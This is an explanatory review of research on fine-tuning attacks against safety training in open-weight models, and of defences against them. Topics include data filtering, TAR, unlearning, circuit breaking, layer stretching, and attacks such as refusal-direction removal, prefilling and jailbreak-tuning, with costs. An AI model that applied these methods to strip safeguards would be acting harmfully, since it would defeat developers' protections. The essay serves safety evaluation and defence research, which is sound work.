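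They consider a model trained on a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (safety training) and a still smaller third one that disturbs the other two. As the third dataset grows, the model fits both of the others less well, and up to a constant factor

loss of fit to safety data ≈ k × loss of fit to pretraining data

where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the safety data. With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 150 million tokens of safety data, k would be 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker spring stretches further.

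The result depends on several assumptions. The datasets must be independent and not overlap, and the responses in each must follow a specific mathematical pattern in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues consider this last assumption the main weakness of the theory. Larger models must also capture longer patterns in the text. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the model fits all the data as a single pool, regardless of order. Real training happens in sequence, and recent examples influence the model far more than their share of the data would suggest. Otherwise, a few hundred examples could not change a model trained on trillions of tokens.

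The experiments partly support the theory. In one, the researchers saved copies of Llama models at successive points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. Training a model back towards an earlier copy produced lower training error than training it forward in every comparison, though sometimes by as little as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The selection account does not obviously explain this asymmetry, since choosing refusal should be about as easy as choosing compliance. But training error is only an indirect measure of how much compute a change takes.

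In another experiment, models were fine-tuned first on 1,000 to 10,000 safe conversations and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Their safety fell quickly at first and then levelled off, and the initial fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Elasticity would explain both trends, but so would the tendency of larger models to learn any new behaviour from fewer examples.

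### Whether more safety training would cost more to undo

These accounts lead to different expectations about what would happen if a developer put far more compute into safety training:

| Account | Effect on the cost of undoing it |
|---|---|
| Selection | little, as long as the model keeps the ability |
| Shallow safety training | little, unless the extra training reaches later tokens |
| Few dimensions | none in particular, but larger models should be easier to change |
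| Elasticity | the cost rises with the amount of safety data |

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more safe conversations lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. This contradicts the clearest prediction of elasticity, which is that safety should fall more slowly with more safety data, because more data means a smaller k, or a stiffer spring. The researchers attribute the result to the greater distance between those models and their pretrained state. That may be right, but it means a developer can't use the theory to predict whether more data will help.

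The experiments with safe conversations covered only a tenfold range of small datasets, but pretraining allows tests with far more data. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They mixed in refusals and harmful text rewritten to explain the danger, either throughout training or only during the last 480 or 240 billion tokens. After all the models were fine-tuned on harmless mathematics, the one given this material during the last 480 billion tokens was the safest under ordinary use, even though another had received it throughout. Timing and quantity varied together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either, but it shows that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data.

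Putting safety data into pretraining seems to help somewhat. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) argues that safety added by fine-tuning alone fails even after further harmless fine-tuning, and *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that models with safety data in their pretraining keep their safety substantially better. It also reports that an ordinary model gained some of this durability by learning from a safety-pretrained one. If durability can be passed on without repeating the pretraining, it probably doesn't come from the amount of compute alone.

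Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, came closest to testing the question against a deliberate attack. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text, inserting a label every hundred words or so to mark the preceding passage as safe or unsafe. The text ended after each unsafe passage, so the model learned to check its own writing and stop. For comparison, they trained a second model with such labels only in post-training. As they fine-tuned both on harmful examples, the second model soon stopped checking its writing, while the first kept doing so for much longer.

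This is only limited evidence that safety training on the scale of pretraining takes more compute to undo, because the model was also protected during fine-tuning. The researchers assumed that a company controlled the fine-tuning, so they mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the attacker's data and made every answer begin with the marker that prompts a safety check. Without these protections, the attack success rate rose from 7 to 79.5 percent, and harmless fine-tuning raised it from zero to 21 percent. A model with ordinary pretraining reached more than 75 percent under the same attack, even with the original examples mixed in.

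The attacker's training set in this experiment had 330 examples. At 500 tokens each, ten passes through it would come to 1.65 million tokens, or about 1/60,000 of the pretraining data. Someone who held the weights could therefore change the model with little compute, despite the labels throughout its 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. The model still had whatever harmful knowledge it had picked up from that text. By contrast, models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained without the dangerous material still resisted tampering after 10,000 updates on 300 million tokens of it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

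## What remains costly: knowledge and skills the model lacks

Teaching a model something it never learned takes more compute than changing how it uses what it knows. The best evidence comes from models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained without text related to biological weapons. These models resisted fine-tuning on 200 times as many tokens as the earlier worked example used. That fine-tuning still cost only about $50 in processor time, and finding the right text may be harder for an attacker than paying for the compute.

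### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models was trained on 550 billion tokens. One used the unfiltered text, while the others used text from which data filtering had removed the documents on the unwanted subjects.

The filter had two stages. The first searched the training text for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted subjects. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then separate the remaining documents that were about an unwanted subject from those that only shared its vocabulary. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the term search had flagged, 8.4 percent of the total.

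Running the classifier took 0.83 percent of the compute used to train a model. This share should be smaller for larger models, since classifying a token takes the same compute regardless of the model's size, while training on it takes more. The filter's share is larger when measured in processor time. The whole filtering run used 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 processor-hours, while training one of the models would take about 16,000 at the speed assumed earlier.

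Filtering also discards harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the classifier catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on subjects outside biology.

The researchers measured the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test.

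### How much fine-tuning the filter withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms. The models remained resistant throughout two passes, which totalled 305 million tokens and about 10,000 updates. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred updates. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but restored none of the missing knowledge.

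As a share of pretraining, the attack used

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055

or 0.055 percent of the tokens, a cost ratio of 1 to 1,800. The ratio in the worked example was 1 to 10 million. Part of the difference comes from the short pretraining of these models. Against the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3, the same 305 million would be 1 to 49,000.

The attacks were cheap in absolute terms, taking 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) interpret this as the total for all four fine-tuning runs that O'Brien and colleagues describe, and estimate that one full run takes about 10 processor-hours, or $50. The usual formula for training compute gives a similar result, with one run requiring 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, or just under nine hours on one H100.

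The defence held against an attack costing about $50, which is weak evidence that it would hold against one costing $5,000. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 updates could run thousands more for very little money. Maiwald and colleagues go further and treat the 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the defence held up to that amount, and they did not look for the point where it fails.

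The experiment is also limited because its models were weak by current standards and its questions test only recall of facts. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and none of the models had learned to follow instructions. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from permitted text on related subjects. Casper and colleagues list this among the open problems, since models can sometimes infer things that no single training document states.

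### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, unless the researchers had also applied circuit breaking, a method used after pretraining to scramble a model's processing of harmful text. But no model, including those with circuit breaking, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with an abstract in the prompt.

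As O'Brien and colleagues note, an attacker who can find the right passage could simply read it, in which case the model adds little. The weakness matters more when a passage is easy to find but hard for a beginner to understand or apply.

### Why filtering suits facts better than attitudes

Filtering pretraining data works much less well against attitudes, such as a willingness to insult people or to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on text from which toxic and harmful content had been removed. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models pretrained on unfiltered text.

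This is probably because a technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that is never trained on those documents has little chance of producing it. Complying with a request takes no special knowledge, and text of every kind contains examples of people answering questions. A developer could not remove all these examples and would not want to, because they also teach the model to be useful. Some exposure to toxic text may help a model recognise it and avoid imitating it.

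Casper and colleagues similarly find in their review that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for toxicity, refusal or niche topics within a science. They consider it an open question whether filtering could separate skills as closely related as attacking and defending computer systems.

A model can be trained to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data, but the result depends on how the data was filtered. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in, training models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions and answer others. A model pretrained with individual medical words and phrases removed refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. A model pretrained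 with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model filtered by word and phrase only had to distinguish unfamiliar words from familiar ones. If so, a developer could teach a filtered model to refuse a whole subject but would struggle to make it refuse only part of one. In a related test, filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

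### How quickly other filtered models catch up

Rathi and Radford also found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Their largest model, trained on data with medical words and phrases removed, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents instead had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one 30th of the compute. Short medical passages turn up in documents about other things, and models learn from them.

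In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general grammar from any text, and can learn it just as well from filtered text, while a larger model also learns the details of each subject, which filtering removes.

The 7,000-fold handicap applies to learning from a general mixture of text, and an attacker can learn the missing subject far more quickly by fine-tuning on that subject alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text and then counted the medical tokens a model needed before it predicted research papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with 1.03 billion parameters needed about 100,000 tokens. They then strengthened the defence by adding a reversed update after every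 50 ordinary ones, which made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. This raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many.

The table compares these results with those of O'Brien and colleagues and of two other groups. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Times are for one H100 at the speed assumed earlier, except those for the protein model, which the researchers estimated themselves.

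| Experiment | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | Cost ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 550 billion | 305 million, still resisting | over 1 to 1,800 | over 9 hours |
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million, strict filter | 3.7 billion | 184 million, half of them biology | 1 to 20 | 12 minutes |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, filter only | 21 billion | 0.10 million | 1 to 200,000 | 2 seconds |
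| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion, with reverse updates | 21 billion | 2.09 million | 1 to 10,000 | 32 seconds |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | 315 billion | 0.8 to 1.3 billion (estimate) | 1 to 400 or 1 to 240 | 12 to 20 hours |

The ratios differ by a factor of 10,000, probably because the experiments define catching up differently. Glarou and Jaggi compared their models with one trained on educational web pages, which included little text in the style of a research paper. A filtered model could close much of the gap by learning how such papers are written. Shilov and colleagues compared theirs with a model trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, and tested both on more articles of the same kind. Catching up took 92 million biology tokens, or two-thirds of what the filter had removed.

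A model can also predict text as well as another model while having less knowledge of the subject. Glarou and Jaggi continued their attack well past the point where the models predicted medical papers equally well, and the model with reverse updates still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. Tests of factual knowledge, like those of O'Brien and colleagues, measure something closer to what an attacker would care about.

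It is also unclear whether catching up gets harder as models grow. It did for the protein models, where the 3-billion-parameter model needed about 50 times the compute of one with a twentieth of its parameters because it was further behind. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute. But they gave larger models more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount, so the results need not conflict. Even the most expensive recovery of the protein models cost under $80.

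### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Some newer methods therefore let the model learn the subject but confine what it learns to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small set of weights for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only those weights changed, and after training the researchers set them to zero. The resulting model took as much fine-tuning to relearn biology as one trained on strictly filtered data. The method slowed the learning of everything else by about 5 or 6 percent.

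The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would normally learn from 965,000 tokens. Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, they seem to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

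Roland and colleagues built separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code, all in one training run. A developer could switch on the virology module for approved laboratories and delete it from any weights it releases. When half the training data was unlabelled, removing a module left the model performing on that subject like one trained with 60 percent of the normal compute, compared with 85 percent after filtering the training data. But the researchers tested resistance to fine-tuning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

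### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure known as a worst-case fine-tuning test (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars to spend on compute, but without the means to pretrain such a model.

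The researchers first removed refusals with a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This brought the refusal rate close to zero without harming the model's other abilities. For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions, including many about errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

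They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
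|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of making a threat | worse | no clear difference |
| Problems in unpublished procedures | worse | clearly better |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused every question. After fine-tuning, it beat the experts' score of roughly 20 percent. Some of that gain came from no longer refusing, and web search supplied information that the model did not need to remember. Its ability to find errors in procedures was harder to improve. The researchers made training data specifically for this skill, but the model still fell short of human experts.

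Fine-tuning improved cybersecurity performance even less. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Web search helped in only 4 percent of attempts. Most failures reflected weak general skills more than weak security skills, as when the model misjudged how long commands would take or gave up too early on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such general skills, and a little more training made no clear difference. Imitating a stronger model's solutions and choosing among several possible next steps each added less than four percentage points.

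According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The test is evidence that fine-tuning adds little where a model lacks the underlying skill, but it cannot establish the most that fine-tuning could add. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and that more elaborate software around the model might have helped. They also did not try further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They did not give the competing open-weight models the same fine-tuning as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead.

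The study also contains a less encouraging result for data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless found gpt-oss no worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut. They suggest that an attacker might gain little by putting the text back. A simpler explanation is that half of a large body of text still covers most of the same material. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, and their filter did have an effect.

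### Skills that can be added cheaply

Other research appears to show that a model can gain new abilities with little compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed techniques that improve an already trained model, such as teaching it to use tools, prompting it to reason in steps, and choosing the best of several answers. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. When a technique required fine-tuning, it typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training.

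Reinforcement learning has since provided more examples. If each of the 90,000 answers in the mathematics training by Morris and colleagues was 500 tokens long, their 7.6-billion-parameter model wrote 45 million tokens. At 2N operations to write each token and the usual 6N to train on it, the run needed

8 × (7.6 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP

or about one 300,000th of the compute used to pretrain the model. At the low efficiency that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, one H100 would take between 4 and 15 hours, at a cost of $11 to $46.

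These results fit the filtering experiments, because the techniques mostly help a model use knowledge it already has or look up what it lacks. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. The mathematics model could already solve most of the school problems, but gpt-oss never succeeded in the simulated networks without hints, so there would have been no successes to reward.

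Teaching a model to use tools could still help an attacker considerably. Web search was one of the two main sources of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. It also bypasses data filtering, since a filtered model can use a document it finds online just as it can use one in its prompt.

### Data as the bottleneck

If 305 million tokens of fine-tuning cost $50, the price of compute will stop very few people. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable text is harder to get than compute. They cite WMDP, whose datasets and test questions reportedly cost more than $200,000, about 4,000 times the price of the compute for the fine-tuning.

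The comparison is rough, because the $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions and covered subjects other than biology. O'Brien and colleagues guess that an attacker's dataset might cost tens of thousands of dollars. But it could cost more than WMDP, which is harmless by design, because text that explained how to do something dangerous would have to come from rarer experts, who might not cooperate. Nobody has measured how the effort put into such a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

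Teaching a model knowledge and skills it lacks would be hardest for beginners. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. An attacker who needs an expert to teach the model could ask the expert for help directly, but a trained model can help many people who have no access to the expert.

A training dataset, like an adapter that removes refusals, needs to be made only once. WMDP's biology documents are available only to researchers who register, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text that their filter removed. These precautions make sense because the text a good filter removes is what an attacker would want to train on. They don't help if an unfiltered model with similar abilities is available, because the attacker can use that model, which already has the knowledge, and skip the relearning.

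In some fields the data are already public. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of data out of their $80 because most of the relevant protein sequences are free to download. But when they removed only some families of viruses from pretraining, the models got worse mainly at those families, and training on the others did not make up for it. An attacker would therefore need sequences from the specific family they wanted the model to learn, and restricting access to sequences from a few dangerous families might be enough to keep that knowledge out of a filtered model.

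## Training models to resist modification

Developers can try to train a model so that fine-tuning does not easily remove its safeguards. Several such defences work well against the attacks their designers tried, but other researchers have undone most of them, usually by changing the attack slightly or running it for longer. The compute for this typically costs a few dollars.

### The aim and its upper limit

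This training aims to increase the training steps, data or compute an attacker needs to change a model's behaviour, while leaving the model as useful as before. Either goal is easy to achieve alone. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that overwriting the weights with noise would make a model very resistant to tampering but useless.

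No defence can make the cost unlimited, because someone who holds the weights can change all of them and, at worst, can discard their values and pretrain the model from scratch. Undoing a safeguard therefore never has to cost more than training an equivalent model, which is about $13 million of compute in the 70-billion-parameter example. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers with budgets that large. The practical question is where between $1.31 and $13 million a defence can set the cost.

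The order of events also favours the attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer settles on a defence before release, while the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the released weights. The developer can't respond by training for longer, because the attacker already has the weights.

### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known defence is tampering attack resistance, or TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeatedly attacks it during training. The training looks for weights θ that minimise

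λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, typically 64 steps of fine-tuning, and the average covers several kinds of attack. L_TR is low when the attacked model is still safe. L_retain is low when the unattacked model still predicts harmless text well and processes it much as it did before. The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness.

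TAR's objective has two levels because one training process runs inside another. In the inner process, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model to make it harmful. The outer process then adjusts the starting weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result of the attacker's 64 steps may not be feasible, so TAR instead calculates the correction at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, as if the attack had only added a fixed amount to them.

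The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's error, as an earlier method had done, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

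An undefended Llama 3 8B scored 70.5 percent on the biology questions from WMDP, where guessing scores 25 percent. The version defended with TAR scored 28.1 percent before any attack and an average of 35.2 percent after 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The defence also reduced accuracy on other subjects, by an average of 10.6 points across the three versions trained with TAR. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 64 percent for the TAR model, compared with 73 percent for a model with ordinary safety training.

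### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, unlike data filtering, which keeps the model from learning it. The simplest version, gradient difference, trains the model to predict text badly on the forbidden subject and well on other subjects. Another version, RMU, pushes the model's activations on forbidden text towards a random direction, so that later layers receive little usable information.

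Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, is closely related. It trains the model to push its activations on harmful text, x′, towards right angles with the original activations, x, by driving the dot product x · x′ towards zero. Developers use it to block knowledge and to strengthen refusals.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied eight of these methods, including TAR, to Llama 3 8B and attacked the resulting models in 11 ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the weights or activations. The table gives scores on the biology questions for five of the methods, along with a rating of each model's conversation quality before any attack.

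| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking kept prompt attacks from extracting the knowledge and hardly affected the model's conversation, but fine-tuning brought most of the knowledge back. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could easily undo the best unlearning methods. TAR resisted fine-tuning much better, but the resulting model's writing was often not fluent, so its low score after the attack may partly reflect general damage to the model.

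### Repeating the attacks

TAR's resistance also depended on exactly how the attacker trained the model. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the original code to repeat three of the original attacks on the released TAR model. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three failed and one partly succeeded. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. In the best run of each attack, the model scored above 60 percent on the biology questions.

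Some runs failed, apparently because TAR made the first few updates so large that they wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. Starting the training more gently avoided most of this and made the attack reliable. At 512 tokens per example, the 1,000-step attack would take one H100 about 66 minutes and cost $3.28.

The knowledge was still in the model after TAR was applied. Qi and colleagues restored much of it by fine-tuning on text that TAR's designers had chosen as safe to keep. RepNoise, a defence that pushes activations on harmful requests towards random noise, failed a similar test, in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. An early version of TAR scored above 45 percent without any fine-tuning once the researchers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

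Averages can hide this kind of weakness. The TAR paper eventually reported results against 28 attacks, but 20 of these used the same dataset with different settings. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the worst result is a better measure of the defence than the mean.

### Longer attacks and wider searches

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker keeps training the model. They reviewed 15 defences and found two broad strategies. Some defences, including TAR and RepNoise, are meant to stop the model learning harmful behaviour. Others allow it to learn but are meant to make its general ability collapse at the same time. SEAM, for example, trains the model so that updates which improve its harmful answers also worsen its ordinary ones.

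One study applied six defences to each of four models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, making three passes over 9,000 harmful examples in each run. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than it was at release. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on Zephyr 7B, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. At 500 tokens per example, each run would take about 27 minutes and cost $1.35.

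Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *TamperBench*, attacking 21 open-weight models in nine ways. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five had added defences. Some attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples and others on harmless ones, and one altered its internal representations as it ran. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the most harmful version of the model that lost no more than a tenth of the original's score on a general exam. Without this limit, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but had lost most of their ability.

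They drew three main conclusions:

- The most damaging attack was usually a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful examples with a prompting trick. It came top for 14 of the 21 models, though its average harmfulness of 0.84 was only slightly above the 0.82 for plain fine-tuning.
- Post-training had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful after an attack if they had gone through post-training, while Llama 3 models were somewhat more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers.
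- The added defences mostly failed. Every model reached a harmfulness of more than 0.74 under at least one attack.

TAR again did best, lowering the worst result for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the defended model scored 18 percent on the exam, compared with about 45 percent for the original. Some defences also worked against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data only 2 percent harmful. One of them, Booster, cut harmfulness in Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings. Against the full attack, harmfulness ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of Booster they tried.

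Larger models were no more resistant in the few tests that included them. Fine-tuning on 64 examples took Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Attacks that involve no training

Defences against fine-tuning may do little against other attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested the defences TAR and SEAM against refusal-direction removal and prefilling (writing the first few words of the model's answer for it). These attacks raised success rates, which had mostly been below 10 percent, to between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model and the set of requests.

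Nearly all of the effect came from removing the refusal direction. On one set of requests, this raised the success rate from 2 to 73 percent for Llama 3.1 8B trained with SEAM, and from 5 to 26 percent for the same model trained with TAR. Prefilling alone raised each rate by 4 percentage points.

These figures somewhat overstate an attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues created up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version complied. With a single version chosen in advance, the two success rates were 58 percent and 6 percent. An attacker could still keep several versions, and ten well-chosen ones achieved 85 percent of the full effect on average.

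*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* had already shown how much refusals depend on an answer's opening. According to the conference abstract of the new study, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, current defences are still shallow in this sense.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence, abliteration-resistant tuning, which works like TAR but simulates a different attack. At each training step, it removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, measures how readily the copy produces harmful answers, and adjusts the original to make them less likely. They summarise the reduction in attack success as 10 to 20 percent, but the results varied widely. In Google's Gemma 3 1B, the defence cut the success rate of removing the refusal direction from 93 to 49 percent when used alone, and from 76 to 55 percent when added to TAR. Used alone,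 it also made the model refuse 11 percent of harmless requests, up from none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the defence did nothing to stop fine-tuning unless it was combined with TAR, and even then fine-tuning succeeded 43 percent of the time.

### Slowing the attacker's learning

Another approach leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes its weights hard to train. Training moves each weight a small distance at a time, and the largest safe step depends on the curvature of the error, meaning how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. If L is the greatest curvature, the standard safe step size is

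η = 1/L

so a developer who makes L a thousand times larger forces the attacker to take steps a thousand times smaller. At some point the steps are too small to have any effect.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this by stretching some of the weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the stretching. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 2. The developer could replace it with two layers, one that multiplies by 2,000 and one that multiplies by 0.001, without changing the output. If training then adds 0.001 to the second multiplier, the output doubles. Adding 0.001 to the original 2 would have changed the output by only 0.05 percent.

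The method takes seconds to apply and barely affects test scores. With enough stretching, ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B broke the model at every learning rate tested. Harmless fine-tuning also breaks the model, which removes one of the main reasons for releasing weights.

It also fails against anyone who knows what the developer did. The attacker can multiply the two layers back together, as 2,000 × 0.001 is 2 again. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a more general limit, which would apply even if the developer hid the changes. Their proof has two parts:

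1. If the training data are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify signals much, the only way to raise the curvature without limit, while keeping the model's outputs the same, is to change the weight matrices.
2. If M is the largest factor by which any of a network's n weight matrices stretches its input, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers.

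For example, if M is a million, adding two layers for each original one (k = 3) reduces it to 100. The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, but the developer has to multiply M by a large factor to raise k by one. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with one defended layer, the attacker needed one extra layer when the stretching was 100,000-fold and three when it was a billionfold. When every layer of a 360-million-parameter model was defended, the attacker had to make the model four to ten times larger. Even at ten times the size, each training step took less than three times as long.

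The theorem shows that this kind of slowing can't guarantee protection against a capable attacker. It doesn't rule out defences that work in other ways, such as keeping knowledge out of the model in the first place.

### How large a multiplier would be useful

Rosati and colleagues also measured how quickly fine-tuning restored biology knowledge in models to which earlier defences had been applied. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much each defence multiplies the attacker's work. The table shows the fewest fine-tuning steps needed to pass 60 percent at any of five learning rates.

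| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Steps | Multiple of undefended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 20 | 2 |
| RMU | 23 | 2.3 |
| Circuit breaking | 23 | 2.3 |
| RepNoise | 30 | 3 |
| TAR | 66 | 6.6 |

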